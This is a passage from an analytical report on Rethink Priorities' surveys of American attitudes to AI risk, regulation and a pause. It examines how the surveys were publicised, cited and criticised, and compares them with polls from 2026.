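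The middle column paraphrases the statements. Everyone in this half of the sample rated the statements about danger and acceleration, but each person saw only one of the two ethics statements. The plain version of the ethics statement was new in 2025.

In the 2024 wave, people who agreed more with "ethics over speculation" also tended to agree more with the danger statement, the opposite of what would be expected if they saw the two kinds of harm as rivals. The correlation was 0.49 on a scale from −1 to +1. People who agreed more with acceleration tended to agree less with both statements, with correlations of −0.34 for danger and −0.18 for ethics over speculation. The signs were the same in 2025, and people who worried more about AI also agreed more with all the statements about risk.

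A tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes could explain some of the positive correlation, but not all of it. The same tendency would also have raised the correlations with acceleration, which were negative.

The new ethics statement, which left out the comparison to speculative harms, gives further evidence. Average agreement was 0.4 points higher than with the original, and the correlation with the danger statement was stronger. Around 1,400 people saw each version, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Some respondents evidently cared about bias and privacy but did not want to play down other dangers. Jamie E and Moss conclude that the public is concerned about both kinds of harm.

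However, respondents could agree with every statement without having to choose between them. The one statement that did set priorities, putting ethics over speculation, still got a mean of 1.0, so many people who accept that AI could endanger humanity may want regulators to deal with bias and privacy first. Respondents more clearly favored the risk statements over acceleration. In 2024, Jamie E and Moss estimated that about 73% of adults would agree more with either risk statement than with acceleration. This figure is also a Probability of Superiority, but it compares two answers from the same person, so it is closer to a share of people. Older adults were especially negative about acceleration. In 2025, the only groups with a slightly positive average view of it were 18- to 24-year-olds and Asian Americans.

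### AI among charitable causes

Pulse also asked about AI risk as one of ten causes that donors might support. In 2024, 40% of respondents rated how important each cause was, and the other 60% rated how much they supported donations to it. Jamie E and Moss (2024) report in a companion post, also titled *Pulse 2024*, that cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both measures. AI risk was in the bottom half for importance, along with pandemic preparedness, existential risk and farmed animal welfare, which came last. For donations, AI risk ranked slightly below farmed animal welfare. Even so, respondents rated almost every cause much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important".

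Democrats and Republicans gave AI risk similar ratings for importance, whereas climate change averaged 8.7 among Democrats and 5.8 among Republicans. Rethink Priorities takes the agreement on AI as a sign that safety regulation could win support from both parties. But people who agree on how important a problem is can still disagree about what government should do. In the Vanderbilt policy centre's 2023 poll, for example, Democrats supported a federal agency for AI far more than Republicans did.

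## How were the polls used and criticised, and do they fit what polls find in 2026?

Rethink Priorities publicised its 2023 results in a press release, and researchers who review opinion on AI have since cited them. There is no known citation by Congress or a federal agency. The main criticism of the polls is that Rethink Priorities has a stake in the answers. Other pollsters' 2026 polls also find that Americans prefer caution, but they show far less optimism about AI than Rethink Priorities found in April 2023.

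### What Rethink Priorities made of its own results

Rethink Priorities issued the release on 28 September 2023 to cover the two polls and the follow-up study on disagreement. The headline was that most Americans support AI regulation and believe that "AI risk mitigation is a global priority". Rethink Priorities also reported less alarming findings in the release. Most adults worried little about AI, very few picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, and more people expected good from it than harm.

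The omissions mostly made the findings look firmer than they were. Rethink Priorities reported that 70% of Americans think AI should be regulated, but not that the question compared the regulator to the FDA. The headline's "AI risk" is broader than the CAIS statement, which is about extinction. The release also left out that Elsey and Moss had called the April results preliminary, and it omitted the June warning that people who agree with the statement may still reject specific policies. According to the release, 7.9% of those who disagreed with the statement thought AI was not yet a threat, but the figure in the underlying follow-up study is 21.6%.

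The release also omitted the advice at the end of the April report. Elsey and Moss expected the public to be receptive to well-designed regulation and to efforts to stop AI companies from racing each other recklessly. But they thought there might be "little mass appeal" for "more extreme stances", particularly because people expected a lot of good from AI. They didn't specify which stances they meant, and they stressed that they were describing public opinion, not saying what it should be. In June, Jamie E and Moss added that communicators should expect many listeners to start out thinking extinction is very unlikely.

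This was informed guesswork, since the published questions did not cover a ban and the team had not tested any campaign messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later tested some in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asking 1,063 people to compare four messages at a time over 15 rounds. Messages about jobs and children scored best, and those about existential risk scored worst in every demographic group. That fits Elsey and Moss's suggestion that people find job losses easier to imagine than extinction. However, the method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme could still have moved some people.

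### Who has cited the polls

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary of about 28 surveys, used Rethink Priorities' finding of 51% support for a pause as one of several results showing that most people favour pausing some AI development. It called the figures on extinction "striking but misleading". One survey had found a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100, and Rethink Priorities had found 15%. AI Impacts argued that the true estimate must be well below 15%, because people consider several other dangers bigger. That does not strictly follow, since someone could put AI at 15% and nuclear war at 30%. But because the two medians are so far apart, neither is a reliable measure of what people believe.

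AI Impacts also pointed out that 10% of people in Rethink Priorities' survey thought AI was already smarter than humans, compared with 6% and 22% in two other polls. It suspected that surveys about AI attract an unusual number of careless or joking answers. If so, such answers could also affect other small percentages, such as the 9% of adults who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years.

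Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) made lighter use of the June poll in *Views on AI aren't binary*, which argues that people exaggerate the split between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study future catastrophes. They cite the poll once, to support the remark that some members of many demographic groups take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and others do not. The poll supports this only loosely, because the CAIS statement mentions extinction but not loss of control. Pulse would have suited the argument better, since it showed that people who care about bias and privacy also tend to see AI as a danger to humanity, but Rethink Priorities was still collecting the first wave when the paper came out in September 2024.

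The most thorough of the three works is *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The review cites the 70% support for an FDA-like regulator and notes that this includes people who only "leaned yes". It describes the 70% as a share of respondents, although the figure is a population estimate. It also lists Monmouth University's 55% for a similar question, without discussing the 15-point difference. It includes the June poll and the follow-up study among its examples of research on extreme risks.

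Dreksler and colleagues complain that too few studies examine how much concern about AI affects people day to day, which Rethink Priorities' worry question was meant to measure. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, an April 2025 article for the Brookings Institution, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues wrote that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. They did not mention Pulse, which hardly qualified because it had had two waves and a change of panel since 2023.

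Elsey and Moss hoped to inform policy and advocacy, but there is no public evidence that the polls changed a law, a regulation or a campaign. It is unclear how much journalists and campaigners used them. Any influence through the team's private commissions would be hard to detect.

Campaigners now have newer polls to cite, including some they commissioned. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists one conducted for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Pause letter. That poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on development and almost three in four wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals".

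### Does the pollster's stake matter?

In a footnote to its summary, AI Impacts described the AI Policy Institute as an advocacy group and added that Rethink Priorities and two other pollsters "may have agendas too". It gave no example of a slanted result, but the concern is reasonable because Rethink Priorities has ties to a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes. In a later report on British opinion, Rethink Priorities wrote that public awareness of the risk was relevant to how "we should engage in outreach" about it. This suggests the organisation has an interest in how receptive the public appears to be.

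Rethink Priorities funded both 2023 polls itself. No outside client could push for a particular answer, but none could object to a question either.

Jamie E and Moss's decision to withhold three questions from the June poll is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether the answers were less favourable to the case for action. According to the method section, the poll covered the importance of AI risk "as a policy issue". None of the published questions measures this directly, so the withheld ones may have been about that. If the withheld questions came before the CAIS statement, they could also have affected how people responded to it.

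In its defence, Rethink Priorities published detailed information about its methods. Elsey and Moss printed the questions and answer options on their charts and followed the disclosure checklist of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which covers sponsorship, recruitment, exclusions and limitations. They toned down YouGov's wording of the pause question to avoid nudging people towards the answer the researchers seemed to want.

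The results are also evidence against the charge of bias. If bias had inflated them, Rethink Priorities should have found more alarm than other pollsters, but it found less support for a pause than YouGov did and more disagreement with the CAIS statement. Its finding that most people hardly worry about AI would also be of little use to campaigners. In their list of surveys on extreme risks, Dreksler and colleagues warn that one came from an advocacy group, the Campaign for AI Safety, that disclosed little about its methods. They attach no such warning to Rethink Priorities' work in the same list.

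Still, the questions were not equally balanced. Elsey and Moss describe no counterargument in the question on regulation, which produced their largest majority. The June respondents judged the CAIS statement without hearing from its critics. Later polls can help show whether mentioning the costs would have made much difference.

### How the findings compare with polls from 2026

By September 2026 even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That month the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults released on 30 September. The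 magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, as Jain describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

None of these pollsters repeated Rethink Priorities' questions, but some of theirs came close.

| Subject | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Nearest question in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 51% support a pause on certain AI research, 25% oppose it | Quinnipiac University: 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% would slow down |
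| Regulation | 70% want an FDA-like regulator, 21% do not | Quinnipiac University: 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, 9% would not |
| Good and harm | 48% expect more good, 31% more harm | Quinnipiac University: 34% expect more good in their daily lives, 53% more harm |
| Extinction | 22% think it at least moderately likely within 50 years | Jain: 27% think it likely |
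| Priority | 4% pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction | Jain: 6% put AI among their top two issues |

Of the 2023 findings, support for regulation best fits later polling. Quinnipiac University asked about safety standards for companies "even if it slows down AI development", a drawback that Elsey and Moss do not appear to have mentioned, and only 9% of respondents were opposed. A one-sided question is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the 2023 majority, although Elsey and Moss asked about a new federal agency, which is a different proposal.

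Later polls also find a preference for caution, but how far people want to go depends heavily on the options they are given. Elsey and Moss asked people whether they supported or opposed a pause, and 51% supported it. Quinnipiac University offered four options, and 30% chose to stop development until its safety can be evaluated, which is close to what most people would call a pause. The lower figure does not mean support for a pause has fallen, because many who chose to slow down might accept a pause if it were the only proposal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

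A yes-or-no question produced a very different result the same month. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. This is the best evidence against Elsey and Moss's advice, since a permanent ban is surely among the more extreme stances. But voters had to accept or reject the whole bill, and some may have wanted a regulator enough to overlook the ban. When people could choose a milder measure, as in the Quinnipiac University poll, more chose to slow development than to stop it.

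Of Rethink Priorities' findings, the optimism of April 2023 fits 2026 polling least well. Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, nearly the reverse of Elsey and Moss's result. Part of the difference may come from Quinnipiac's question, which was about people's day-to-day lives rather than AI's effects in general. But there is also evidence that opinion has changed. Quinnipiac's earlier release of 30 March, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that a growing number of Americans expected more harm than good in their daily lives. By September, the university's figures had changed little. Because Quinnipiac repeated the same question, its polls are better evidence of a trend than any comparison with Rethink Priorities' results.

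### Concern, expectation and the problem of trends

Quinnipiac University also found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This need not contradict the 2023 results, because people can be concerned about a disaster they think improbable. Elsey and Moss avoided the word "concerned" in their own questions for that reason. A few months before Quinnipiac's poll, only 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

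Comparing the 27% with a single earlier poll can also suggest a false trend. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of adult citizens thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Belief in extinction would appear to have fallen by 17 points from that figure, but risen by 5 from Elsey and Moss's 22%. A change in public opinion cannot explain the gap between the two 2023 polls, which took place within days of each other and worded the question differently. The Argument also surveyed registered voters instead of all adults.

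Questions about the pace of AI are more alike, but their results are still hard to compare. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63%, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Excluding them and the few who did not answer raises Pew's share to 75% (63 ÷ 84), while AP-NORC's remains about 65%. Worry about the pace of AI therefore either stayed flat or fell by ten points by September, depending on how an analyst treats the undecided.

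Polls more consistently find that people give AI low priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and a quarter of all voters thought this but did not place AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else, which means that expecting extinction made hardly any difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority. The "don't care" in the title of Jain's article is an overstatement, though, since it would cover someone who ranked AI third. Elsey and Moss's question about the single most likely cause of extinction had the same weakness, because it recorded only people's first choice.

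In 2023 Rethink Priorities found almost no difference between the parties on a pause, but a gap may have opened since. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune. President Trump had by then spoken out against a slowdown, which may have influenced Republicans. But in a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the bill. Caution about AI still has majority support, or close to it, in both parties, but the gap varies too much between polls to say whether it has widened since 2023.

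The results by age are also mixed. In April 2023, the oldest adults were the most supportive of a pause. YouGov found a similar tendency in 2026, when 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of those 45 and over said the pace was about right. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over.
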